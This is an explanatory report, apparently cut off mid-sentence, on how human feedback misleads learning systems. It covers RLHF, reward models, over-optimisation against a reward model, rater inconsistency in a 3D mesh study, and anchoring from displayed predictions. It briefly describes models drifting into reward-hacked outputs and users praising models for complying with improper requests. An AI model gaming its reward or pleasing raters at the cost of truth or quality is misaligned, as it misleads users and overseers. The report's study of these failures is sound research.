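# When Human Feedback Misleads AI Systems: Documented Failures and How Designers Detect Them

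## How a person's reaction changes a model

Many AI systems learn from people's reactions to their output. Chatbot developers collect thumbs-up clicks and choices between two answers, music services log which songs listeners skip, and makers of programming tools record which suggestions programmers accept. A human-in-the-loop system repeatedly shows output to people and changes in response to their reactions. A rater is anyone whose judgment the system records, whether a paid annotator, an expert or an ordinary user.

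The method is useful because people can often recognise good work that they could neither specify in a formula nor do themselves. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught a simulated robot to do backflips from 900 human comparisons between short video clips, which took less than an hour. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the approach to summaries of Reddit posts. Raters preferred their smaller model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only imitated human examples. Developers now widely use the technique, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train chatbots. But the training procedure uses a record of people's reactions rather than a direct measure of quality, so mistaken,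 misread or dishonest reactions affect the model in the same way as sound ones.

### One reaction, step by step

The system shows an output, a person reacts, and software records the reaction and converts it into a score or label. A training algorithm uses that score or label to update the model. The updated model determines what the person sees next, and the steps repeat.

The code editor Cursor has an AI model called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a simplified version of the rewards used to train the model: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, so showing it is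 better than showing nothing only when p is above 0.25. The algorithm then makes actions with high rewards more likely and actions with low rewards less likely. Cursor sends the new version to its users, and their reactions are used in the next round of training. When the paper was written, a round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and the acceptance rate rose by 28%. Programmers could not then react to the suggestions the model no longer showed, so the log cannot be used to tell whether they would have welcomed them. The score also depends only on the keypress, so under the simple rule, a programmer who accepts a suggestion and deletes it a minute later still produces a reward of 0.75.

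### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is a reaction a person gives to judge the output, such as a star rating, a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers. Implicit feedback is behaviour that the system interprets as a judgment, such as keeping an edit, continuing a chat or saying thanks. Pressing Tab to accept suggested code is implicit feedback, because the programmer wants the code and is not grading it.

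Explicit feedback is scarce, and it comes only from users who choose to give it. When Meta put its chatbot BlenderBot 3 online in August 2022, users could mark any message with a thumb up or down. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, report that 31% of users did so at least once, but that fewer than one in twenty bot messages received a reaction. They also had three crowdworkers judge samples of the messages. The crowdworkers rated 89.7% of the liked messages as good, compared with 82.5% of those without any reaction, so a like added relatively little information about a message's quality. They also judged 45.8% of the messages that users had flagged as inappropriate to be good.

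Implicit feedback is more plentiful, but someone has to interpret it. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, sort the reactions in chat logs into praise, rephrased requests, complaints with or without a correction, and requests for missing information. These reactions are also hard to count. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, cite a dataset of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations in which an automatic search found feedback in only 38,992, under 4%. Liu and colleagues labelled 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of the later user messages. The samples and definitions differ, but missed feedback probably explains some of the gap, since GPT-4o-mini caught only 36% of the feedback the researchers had marked, even with their improved prompt.

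Liu and colleagues found that the prompts behind praised answers were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen prompts. When they read the prompts, they saw that users tended to praise a model for complying with improper requests. Treating praise as proof of quality would reinforce that compliance.

### Updates within a session and retraining on pooled data

Some systems update while a person is using them. *Power to the People*, by Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, describes such updates as rapid, focused and incremental, meaning that the model changes immediately, in one respect and by a small amount. One of the paper's examples is Crayons, a program that learns to separate foreground from background in a picture. The user paints over a few pixels, the program redraws the boundary, and the user paints again where it is still wrong. The user can see the effect of a mistaken stroke within seconds.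 However, the user's goals may also change. Students who used another program, Wekinator, to train gesture-controlled musical instruments sometimes adjusted their goals to what the program could learn, so their satisfaction at the end did not prove that it had learned what they first wanted.

Language models usually change more slowly. Stiennon and colleagues sent large batches of comparisons to their raters and retrained on everything collected so far. Cursor's engineers say most other providers train on fixed datasets or paid raters' labels and release a new model every few months. Cursor falls in between. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report new versions of the company's coding model as often as every five hours, each trained on reactions pooled from many users. Pooling protects against the occasional careless rating but not against a habit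 that many raters share. The raters may also never see how their reactions changed the model.

The timing of feedback also matters. In a simulation with the video game Pong, Christiano and colleagues used only comparisons gathered at the start of training, which a program answered using the true game score. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless identical volleys. The recorded preferences were correct, but they described early play and did not cover the situations the agent reached later.

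### The reward model

People cannot judge every output in a long training run, so developers often train a reward model, which learns from past human judgments to predict how people would score a new output. The reward model then scores the outputs of the AI system being trained.

The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, dates from 1952. If r(a) is the score of answer a and r(b) the score of answer b, then

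P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of one point raises that to 73%, and a lead of two points to 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to chess players' Elo ratings, in which a difference in points predicts who will win. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), training adjusts the scores to make raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so adding ten points to every answer's score doesn't change the probabilities. A high score means that raters are likely to prefer an answer to its rivals, but the answer may still be bad.

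*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) states the assumptions behind the formula. Each answer has one fixed true value. A rater perceives that value with some personal bias added and picks whichever answer looks better. The difference between the two biases is drawn independently from the same bell-shaped (logistic) distribution for every pair. Under these assumptions, quality has a single stable scale, and raters' errors don't depend on the content.

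If raters favour confident answers whether or not they are correct, the fitting procedure scores confidence higher, because the formula has no separate term for that preference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, therefore treats the formula as a local approximation and the score as a stand-in for whatever raters were responding to. A reward model can also add its own bias. Stiennon and colleagues had people improve summaries with small edits. When the improved version was shorter, human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time, while the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

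Christiano and colleagues adjusted the formula to assume a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, because people make mistakes even when the better option is obvious. This caps the predicted probability that a rater will choose a given option at 95%. The adjustment is the same for every pair, so it accounts for lapses of attention but not for tastes that raters share.

### Random and systematic error

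Random error varies from one judgment to the next with no consistent direction, while systematic error has the same direction each time. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) draws this distinction for labels of any kind and warns that error can distort conclusions even when raters agree closely.

Suppose 101 raters compare two answers, and each independently picks the better one with probability 0.6. On average, 60.6 raters choose it, with a standard deviation of 4.9. A majority needs only 51, so the majority is right about 98% of the time, even though each rater is wrong 40% of the time. Now suppose the worse answer has some appeal, perhaps flattery, that makes each rater prefer it with probability 0.6. The majority is then wrong about 98% of the time, and with 1,001 raters it is almost certain to be wrong. The level of agreement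 is the same in both cases, about 60 raters in 101, so it doesn't show whether the majority is right.

This is the arithmetic of Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. The theorem assumes that voters are competent and independent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains. The flattered raters are perfectly independent but lack competence on this question. A similar result holds for reinforcement learning. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves that averaging over more trial runs reduces the variance of an update but cannot remove a systematic bias in the rewards.

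A bias can matter even if it affects only a minority of raters. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) uses illustrative numbers to work through the hypothesis that distressing work shifts what raters reward. If a fifth of the judgments come from raters whose condition makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain style, the overall preference for that style rises from 50% to 53%. A reward model that fits this exactly scores the style 0.12 points higher. Ideal training then multiplies the odds of the style by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for straying from the original model. With λ at 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 3.3.

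Shared working conditions cause a separate problem by making raters' judgments less independent. In the same paper's example, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between judgments within each group, and provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Researchers have not directly measured this correlation among RLHF raters, so the true loss could be much smaller or larger.

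### Over-optimisation

A developer can also optimise a system so heavily for a predicted or recorded score that its real quality stops improving or gets worse. This is called over-optimisation, and it is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarisers against an early reward model, each more strongly than the last, and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light training improved the summaries. With more training, people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually higher predicted scores went with worse summaries. One over-optimised summariser produced much the same misspelt rant for posts about gymnastics, a broken fridge and a secretive girlfriend, with endings such as "pls halp".

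Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in a simulation, because enough human labels would have cost too much. A large "gold" reward model took the place of people, and smaller reward models learned from its choices. When the system generated n answers and kept the one with the highest predicted score, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd)

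where α and β are fitted constants and d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the system's original output (d is the square root of a quantity called the KL divergence). The gold score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at d = α/β. The gold model labelled every pair without error by its own standard, so bad feedback cannot explain the decline. A fall in quality under heavy optimisation is therefore not, by itself, evidence that raters were wrong.

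Gao and colleagues show that if the predicted score equals the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high predicted score still raises the true score on average, but by less than predicted. Simple random noise therefore does not explain a fall in the true score either, which requires a different kind of error.

More data postpones the problem, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives that the attainable improvement grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation gains nothing and may do harm. Taken literally and without its constants, the formula implies that doubling the improvement that 1,000 comparisons can support would take a trillion comparisons. The paper's experiments,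 again with a large model in place of people and up to 300,000 comparisons, fit the formula closely. Random labelling noise did not change the formula's form, but that noise followed the Bradley–Terry model, so the result may not hold for errors that depend on content.

### What counts as a documented failure

In this report, a documented failure has a recorded human signal, a feedback loop that used the signal or was meant to use it, and a bad result that someone measured or the responsible organisation officially reported. OpenAI officially reported such a result after its GPT-4o update of April 2025. Users' complaints that a chatbot has become worse do not meet this standard unless something connects the change to feedback. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's mechanism does not meet it either, because nobody has yet measured the result.

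Laboratory demonstrations and simulations are a different kind of evidence, and this report labels them as such. The garbled summaries came from a laboratory demonstration. Real people judged them, but the researchers had overtrained the model on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how often products fail this way. In the Pong and gold-model simulations, a program stood in for the rater. Such work can show what follows from a given pattern of feedback, but not whether people produce that pattern.

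The effects of an update are usually more certain than their causes. An A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the new version and the rest keep the old one, can show that an update made a product worse. But if the update changed the feedback signal and several other things at once, the test cannot show which change was responsible.

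## Ratings that change while the system is learning

The Bradley–Terry formula gives every output one fixed value and treats a rater's choices as noisy readings of it. But people who work with a system for an hour may change their goals, become stricter, or miss a fault they would have caught earlier. *The Human in the Infinite Loop* (Ou, Buschek and colleagues, 2022) documents a system that learned from one person at a time and often failed to produce a result that person would accept. The researchers recorded the ratings and later asked the two professional users to explain individual scores.

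### Simplifying 3D models by rating them

A digital 3D model is a mesh of small flat faces called polygons. A computer draws a model faster if it has fewer polygons, so artists remove as many as they can without spoiling its appearance. The researchers' industrial partner had models with millions of polygons, and its artists usually needed days or weeks to process them by hand. Software can remove the polygons, but someone has to choose its settings, and the program in this study had nine. No formula determines which result is best. A good mesh has to look right, keep its volume and have well-aligned edges, and an artist may give up a little of one quality for a large gain in another.

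The artist uploaded a model, and a server returned four simplified variants made with different settings. The artist could enlarge each variant and display its edges as a wireframe. He then rated it from 1 (terrible) to 5 (excellent), or 0 to skip it if its geometry was faulty. The server used the ratings to choose the settings for four new variants. The rounds continued until the artist was satisfied or reset the process.

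The system learned from the order of the ratings. In an example from Ou and colleagues, an artist rates four variants 3, 4, 5 and 1. The third variant beats the other three, the second beats the first and fourth, and the first beats the fourth, which makes six pairwise preferences. Ratings of 2, 3, 4 and 1 would give the same six preferences, so converting ratings to preferences discards most of the information about how strict the artist was. The researchers preferred comparisons because people are better at telling two things apart than at giving absolute scores.

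### How preferential Bayesian optimisation works

The system used these pairs for preferential Bayesian optimisation, a method that searches for the best settings by asking a person to compare a few results at a time. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (González, Dai and colleagues, 2017) describes a version that compares two results per round. It assumes that every combination of settings x has a hidden score u(x). The person cannot state this score, but it determines how likely they are to choose each result, according to the Bradley–Terry formula with settings in place of answers.

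Nobody can rate every combination of settings, so the method uses a Gaussian process to estimate how untried ones would fare. This is a statistical model in which similar inputs tend to have similar outputs, so each comparison also provides information about nearby settings that nobody has seen. For any two combinations, the model estimates the probability that one would beat the other and how uncertain that estimate is.

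Under the rule that worked best in González and colleagues' tests, the program chooses the next pair by first drawing one plausible version of the person's preferences at random from the model. The first candidate is the combination with the highest average chance of winning under that version. The second is the one whose result against the first is hardest to estimate. The person picks a winner, and the program adds the result to its data, refits the model and repeats the cycle. At the end, it reports the combination with the highest average chance of winning.

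González and colleagues tested the method on four standard mathematical functions with one or two inputs, allowing 200 comparisons each. On one function, a rival method that ignored similarities between settings needed about 4,000 rounds to come close to its final result. However, a program made the choices instead of people, using the Bradley–Terry formula and hidden scores that never changed, so the tests show how efficient the method is when its assumptions hold.

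González and colleagues point out that a ranking of several items can be converted directly into pairwise comparisons, and *Preferential Batch Bayesian Optimization* (2020) develops the method for rounds of more than two items. *DT-PBO* (2025) proposes an easier-to-interpret model based on decision trees but keeps the basic assumption that the method is estimating a hidden utility function.

### Results in the field and in the laboratory

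Two full-time 3D artists, one with more than three years' experience and the other with more than eight, used the system almost daily for three months. They produced 549 rating sequences, each covering the work on one model from upload to the end of rating. Of these, 415 ended in the first round, before the artist had asked for any optimisation. The other 134 lasted an average of 4.1 rounds and a maximum of 23. Only 16 of them, or 11.9%, ended with a result that satisfied the artist.

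The researchers then recruited 20 people for a laboratory study. Four had more than a year of industrial experience in 3D modelling, and the rest had none. Each participant simplified five objects, once with the wireframe visible and once without. The researchers stopped any session that reached the 11th round. Of the 200 sessions, 97 (48.5%) ended with a satisfactory result.

The higher success rate does not show that novices give better feedback than experts. The laboratory models were simpler, and the participants seem to have been easier to please, since the variants they rated "excellent" had lost 65% of their polygons on average, compared with 76% in the field. The field percentage also leaves out every sequence that ended in the first round.

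If the optimisation had worked as intended, average ratings would have risen from round to round and their spread would have shrunk. Ou and colleagues looked for these trends in the 79 laboratory sessions that lasted at least four rounds. In a first test, they classed 36 of these sessions as stationary, meaning that the ratings fluctuated around a constant level. Among the other 43, average ratings rose significantly in only four, and the spread shrank significantly in only one. The system's estimate of the best polygon reduction rose significantly in three sessions and fell in six.

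These tests are weaker evidence against the system than they appear. The 79 sessions exclude everyone who was satisfied within three rounds. Trend tests also have little power in short sessions. Four averages can occur in 24 orders, two of which are a steady rise and a steady fall, so even a steady rise over four rounds has a two-sided p-value of 2/24, or 0.083, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Ratings could also stay level while the models improved, if the participants' standards rose at the same pace. The reduction figures do not show whether the models improved, because removing fewer polygons is sometimes better.

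### Three sets of ratings that the artists explained

The researchers discussed some of the odd ratings with the two artists. In one round, an artist had rated four versions of a head 5, 3, 4 and 1, although the last two were identical. The second version, rated 3, therefore ranked both below and above the same mesh. The artist confirmed that his ratings depended strongly on what he had seen before, and said that he tended to give one model a terrible rating in every round. He also said that he sometimes withheld a higher score because he had "decided on a different objective", such as better appearance with less reduction.

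In the second case, the other artist rated two nearly identical versions of a cylinder 4 and 3, although the one rated 3 had fewer polygons and better symmetry. He said the software had handled the difficult inner edges better in the version he preferred. The researchers replied that both versions had similar defects there. This is weaker evidence of inconsistency, because an expert may reasonably care more about an edge than about polygon count.

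In the third case, the same artist gave all four versions of a wheel a rating of 5, although one had faulty geometry at the back and should have received a 0. The program had shown the wheel from the front, and he had judged it quickly from the visible tyre and his experience with a similar model.

### Which assumptions the explanations break

Ou and colleagues explain the failures with several ideas from the psychology of judgment. Each conflicts with a different part of the optimiser's model.

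One explanation is anchoring, the tendency of earlier information to pull later judgments towards it. In the formula, the chance that one variant beats another depends only on the two variants. If that chance also depends on what the artist saw in earlier rounds, the same pair can produce different results in round two and round nine, and the model has no variable to account for the change. The artist's account of his ratings fits this explanation, though experiments that vary what people see first test it more directly.

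The assumption of one fixed u(x) fails when the user's goal changes. Suppose an artist first wants as few polygons as possible and prefers variant A to variant B three times. He then decides that appearance matters more and prefers B to A three times. All six choices were clear and correct for his goal at the time, but the best-fitting probability that he prefers A is 50%, so the model treats the two variants as equally good. More comparisons under the new goal would eventually outweigh the old ones, but a session of a few rounds may end before that happens.

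Loss aversion is the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. Ou and colleagues suggest that artists who had already seen a decent result became attached to it and rejected new variants that were objectively better. The value of a variant then depends on what the artist already has, but u(x) depends only on the settings. One artist said that it "gets frustrating to see the more flawed output" after a partly good result. Frustration may do less harm to the optimiser than the paper implies. If an artist lowers all his ratings equally, their order stays the same, and so do the six preferences. He would mainly be less willing to accept a result and stop.

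The missed fault on the wheel is an error of observation. The formula allows for errors, but only as random departures from the person's true preference. When the camera starts at the front, the person can't see any faults at the back, so the ratings repeatedly favour damaged variants. This error is systematic, so more ratings from the same angle would reinforce it.

The researchers also suggest that artists became less sensitive to small improvements after seeing several good meshes. The optimiser's model partly accounts for this, since it predicts nearly random choices between variants of nearly equal quality. Finally, the method assumes that the user always has a preference, but an artist comparing a smoother mesh with a smaller one may have none, especially after many rounds.

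### Whether the ratings caused the failures

Ou and colleagues acknowledge that they examined only statistical correlation, but they think the failures probably began with human error because every sequence started from the same initial model. That argument is weak. Sharing an initial model rules out different starting points as the cause of differences between sessions, but it does not rule out a fault in that model or in the polygon software, which would have affected every session.

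The software may have been unable to produce a good variant. According to the paper, automatic methods often give unusable results for large models and awkward shapes. If no combination of the nine settings gave an acceptable mesh, the software could not have found one even with perfectly consistent ratings.

The optimiser may also have had too little data. Field sequences averaged 4.1 rounds of six pairs, or about 25 comparisons, and a laboratory session of 11 rounds gave at most 66. González and colleagues allowed 200 comparisons for problems with one or two settings, and they name the number of settings as a limitation of their method. With nine settings, the optimiser might have failed even if the rater had been perfectly consistent.

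A control condition could have separated these explanations. If a program with fixed preferences had rated the variants and the system had reached good results within a few rounds, human inconsistency would be the more likely cause. The paper mentions simulated users as an idea for further study. The researchers ran no A/B test in the field because they had few users and did not want to confuse them by silently changing the system's behaviour.

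Another limitation is that the 134 field sequences came from only two artists, so one person's habit, such as giving a terrible rating in every round, could affect a large part of the data. The 415 sequences that ended in the first round are even harder to interpret, because the artists may have liked one of the first four variants or may have given up. The system satisfied the artists in 431 of 549 cases (79%) if all 415 were successes, but in only 3% if none were.

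The study therefore shows that the loop often failed once optimisation began and that at least some ratings were contradictory or mistaken, but not how many failures better ratings would have prevented.

### Categories that change during labelling

Other researchers have observed changing judgments in people who were only labelling or grading, with no optimiser influencing what they saw next. In *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) use the term "concept evolution" for changes in a labeller's idea of a category. Someone sorting pictures into "cat" and "not cat" has to decide whether lions and cat posters count as cats, and may later change their mind.

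*Better Machine Learning Through Data* (Amershi, 2016) reports a study in which nine machine learning experts labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. On average they gave the same label 81.7% of the time, so about 37 pages got a different label the second time. For six of the nine, a test of symmetry, which compares how many labels switched in each direction, showed a significant change. Careless slips that are equally common in both sessions produce about as many switches one way as the other, so a significant result suggests that the person's boundary between labels had moved.

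Kulesza and colleagues responded with a labelling tool that let people sort items into groups within each main category, tag the groups, and move, merge or split them later. Someone who changed their mind about cat posters could move the whole group at once. In the team's experiments, people labelled more consistently with this tool than with ordinary labelling and, according to Amershi, also revised more labels.

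Language models have made the problem more visible because their outputs vary and users often discover what they dislike only when they see it. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, studied nine practitioners who used a tool called EvalGen to build automatic checks for a language model's answers. The users marked sample answers as good or bad, and the tool selected the checks that best matched those marks. Users needed criteria to grade the answers, but grading changed their criteria, and some went back to alter earlier grades. The researchers call this "criteria drift". Checks selected from the first grades would have matched a standard the user no longer held.

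Such drift isn't necessarily error, since a user who notices a new kind of fault and adds a criterion for it may be judging better than before. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that people's criteria changed after they had seen outputs, but raises the question of how much of this is genuine drift and how much is a reaction to the particular examples shown. An optimiser should give old ratings less weight if the user has learned something lasting, but those ratings may still be the better guide if the latest examples merely drew attention to formatting.

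### Rating the same thing twice

In a test–retest study, people rate the same item on two occasions and researchers compare the ratings. *I Like It... I Like It Not* (Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver, 2009) applied this method to film ratings to estimate how much noise users' inconsistency adds to recommender system data.

In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) used a repeated idea to check whether a system had really improved. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas from 0 to 10 in two waves, usually a few weeks apart. Each wave contained six AI-generated ideas and one human-written idea that, unknown to the participants, was the same both times. The ratings of the repeated idea had an intraclass correlation of 0.59, where 1 would mean perfect agreement between the waves. Zhang and colleagues calculated that one person's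 rating had to move by about 4.4 points before the change could confidently be considered more than measurement noise.

Between the two waves, the researchers adjusted a language model's scoring to match the first-wave ratings, then used the adjusted scoring to select the second set of AI-generated ideas. The adjusted scoring agreed better with the first-wave ratings. But the apparent improvement in the selected ideas disappeared once the researchers corrected for how each person's rating of an idea repeated in both waves had changed. Without the repeated idea, they could have mistaken more generous ratings for better ideas.

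The correction is itself uncertain. Ratings of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points on average, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01, so the average may not have changed. Nearly half of the AI-generated ideas appeared in both waves, which left less room for improvement. The researchers could not show a lasting gain from tuning the system to one set of ratings.

Two further results bear on Ou and colleagues' explanations. Participants weighted originality, clarity and other qualities consistently between the waves, so unstable ratings do not always mean that goals have changed. The average quality of the ideas shown just before the repeated one did not significantly predict its rating, which gives no support to a simple anchoring effect within a session. However, the participants rated a handful of separate ideas, while the artists compared successive versions of one object.

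### Errors under time pressure

People also make mistakes when they know what they want but have too little time. Tegen, Davidsson and Persson (2023) studied this in *Human Factors in Interactive Online Machine Learning*, using a task with clear right answers. Eighteen volunteers taught a program to tell cats from dogs. They saw one, three, six or nine pictures at a time and had four seconds for each set, so with nine they had less than half a second per picture. The program learned from each label as it arrived.

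The volunteers' labels were fairly accurate with one or three pictures, worse with six and worse again with nine. The researchers also ran the same program on the same sequences of pictures with correct labels throughout. With one or three pictures, the program learned about equally well from people and from correct labels, but with nine it learned clearly less well from people. This control, which the 3D study lacked, makes it much more convincing that the labels caused the poorer learning. Everyone did the tasks in order of increasing difficulty, though, so fatigue may have added to the effect of time pressure.

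The way the program recorded feedback made the problem worse. Once it had learned enough to guess, it preselected "cat" or "dog", and the volunteer only had to click if the guess was wrong. If the volunteer did nothing, the program stored its guess as a human label, whether the volunteer agreed or hadn't had time to check the picture. It could therefore train on its own mistakes.

Tegen and colleagues also tested a partial remedy. In half of the sessions, the program showed only the pictures it was least certain about, on average 62% of them. With one or three pictures, this made little difference or was slightly worse, but with six or nine, the program learned better than when it showed everything. It chose reasonably well which pictures to withhold, as its guesses were right for 85% of those and 64% of the ones it showed. Nobody had a chance to correct its wrong guesses on the other 15%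 of the withheld pictures.

### Proposed remedies for the 3D system

Ou and colleagues propose several changes to their interface but did not test them. One is a timeline where users can save intermediate results, return to them and compare them with new ones. This could make users less afraid of losing a good result and give them a steadier reference point. It might also strengthen anchoring, because an early favourite would stay in view.

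The interface could also tell users whether the system is exploring unfamiliar settings or refining promising ones. An artist who knows that a round is exploratory may be less frustrated by a bad variant and less inclined to judge it against the previous round. The researchers suggest highlighting the parts of the mesh that changed between rounds, so that artists are less likely to overlook faults. This might have revealed the fault at the back of the wheel, if the highlight had been visible from the front. They add that letting artists mark which part of a mesh led to a rating might also have helped.

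Their last proposal is to occasionally show earlier results again and check whether the ratings agree, which designers also do as a routine check on raters. The researchers note that this takes extra rounds and assumes that the user's preferences are stable. If an artist has changed his goal, a different rating for the same mesh is correct, and the system would need to ask him why the rating changed before deciding which one to keep.

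## Answers shaped by what the system shows

The 3D artists judged each mesh partly by the ones they had seen before it. This kind of anchoring does more damage when the system shows its own guess at the answer. If a film site shows a predicted rating of four stars, for example, the viewer's rating moves towards four. The site then stores that rating as independent evidence that the prediction was right, even though the prediction influenced it.

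### Ratings of films, television and jokes

In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) tested whether displayed predictions influence ratings by asking people to rate films they had already rated. When the screen showed no prediction, the new ratings were highly consistent with the old ones. When it showed a prediction that the researchers had set one point above or below the person's original rating, people tended to shift their ratings in the same direction.

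Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2011) point out in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* that these people were recalling films they had seen in the past, so they may have relied on the number where their memory had faded. In the paper's three experiments, people instead gave ratings right after seeing something new.

In the first study, Adomavicius and colleagues had 206 people watch the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rate it from 1 to 5. Most of them also saw an invented rating of 1.5 or 4.5, presented as the system's prediction. Among those who saw the prediction before the episode, ratings averaged 2.78 after the low number and 3.48 after the high one, a difference of 0.71 standard deviations. People who saw no prediction gave an average of 3.22. Showing the prediction after the episode had much the same effect, so it probably influenced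 how people converted their opinion into a rating, not how much they enjoyed watching. When the researchers described the system as an early test version, the gap shrank to 0.25 points and was no longer statistically significant.

The second experiment used real predictions from a standard algorithm, which the researchers raised or lowered by 1.5 points for some of the 197 participants. Ratings in the raised and lowered groups differed by 0.52 points, or 0.53 standard deviations. In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes next to predictions altered by between half a point and one and a half points. Each point of alteration moved ratings by an average of 0.35 points, although some people hardly responded and a few people's ratings moved the other way. The equivalent figures are about 0.23 for the sitcom and 0.17 for the second experiment, so the size of the effect depends on the setting.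 *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), a later journal version, concludes from the sitcom result that the effect depends on trust in the system and is not purely numerical.

### Three rounds with a fixed pull

Suppose every viewer would give a film 2 stars without seeing other ratings, but the site starts with a single rating of 4. The site displays the average of all ratings so far, and each new viewer gives a rating 35% of the way from 2 to that average.

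| Round | Displayed average | New rating | New average | New average without the pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 2.70 | 3.35 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 3.35 | 2.47 | 3.06 | 2.67 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 2.37 | 2.89 | 2.50 |

After three rounds the average is 0.89 too high, compared with 0.50 if the viewers had rated independently. The error still shrinks, but reducing it to a tenth of its original size takes about 41 ratings instead of 10. If viewers accepted the displayed number, the average would stay at 4. The cat-and-dog program in the previous section came close to this when it stored its uncorrected guesses as human labels.

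The site also looks more accurate than it is. In the first round its prediction is 2 points too high, but the recorded rating differs from it by only 1.3. Adomavicius and colleagues list this false accuracy as one of three harms. The other two are contaminated training data and the opportunity for manipulation, since anyone who can plant the first few ratings also influences the honest ones that follow. Keeping the 35% constant is a simplification, because the experiments did not follow people through repeated rounds of biased predictions.

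An answer that drifts towards the system's prediction also loses information that only the person has. In *You Know What You Will Like*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) estimated how much could be lost. A prompt on the film site MovieLens asked members how they expected to rate films they had not seen, and in 551 cases the member rated the film at least a day later. The members' expectations had a correlation of 0.69 with their later ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's own predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for stronger models that the researchers trained. Adding the expectations to the models' other inputs reduced the mean squared prediction error by 26%.

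People who state an expectation may later rate in line with it, which would inflate the correlation. But Chen and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.67 for films that members had rated years earlier and since reported as unseen, where the expectation could not have affected the rating. The members' advantage over the models disappeared for old films with many ratings, where the models did as well or better. Members also ignored 98.8% of the prompts, so collecting expectations this way takes many requests.

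### Counting the training data twice

Expert knowledge, like ratings, can repeat what the system has shown the person providing it. Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2018) describe this problem in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*. Designers often show experts the training data, or a summary of what the model has learned from it, to get useful advice. An expert may then repeat a pattern from the display, and the model treats the reply as new knowledge, so it uses the same data twice. If the pattern was a coincidence, the model becomes more confident in it, which is a form of overfitting.

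Suppose a model uses the words in a product review to predict whether the reviewer liked the product. In a small sample, the word "Tuesday" happens to occur mostly in favourable reviews. The model shows a user an 80% probability that the word is relevant, and the user, who has no opinion, replies "80%". An 80% probability is odds of 4 to 1. If the model treats the user's reply as independent of the data, it multiplies the two odds and arrives at 16 to 1, or 94%, even though the user added no new evidence.

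The researchers correct for this by modelling how the user reasons. They assume that the user combines their own knowledge with the displayed information as a rational person would, so the system can work backwards to what the user knew. In the example, the system divides the reported odds by the displayed odds. A reply of 80%, or 4 to 1, gives 4/4 = 1, which adds nothing. A reply of 90%, or 9 to 1, gives 9/4 = 2.25, and multiplying this by the model's own odds of 4 to 1 gives a final estimate of 9 to 1, or 90%. Multiplying the reported odds directly by the model's odds would have given 36 to 1, or 97%.

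This correction improved the model's predictions in a study where 48 participants graded the relevance of words for a similar task. However, the correction depends on the assumption about the user. If someone ignored the display and arrived at 80% independently, their answer is real evidence, and the correction discards it.

### Labelling with a language model's suggestions

Many organisations now have a language model propose labels for a text and ask people to review them. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this arrangement with 410 online workers and more than 7,000 annotations. In the main experiment, workers labelled 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and COVID-19 vaccination, choosing from 20 themes. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. One group worked without help. Three others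 saw GPT-4's suggestions, one as plain text, one as text marked as coming from AI, and one as labels already highlighted on the screen.

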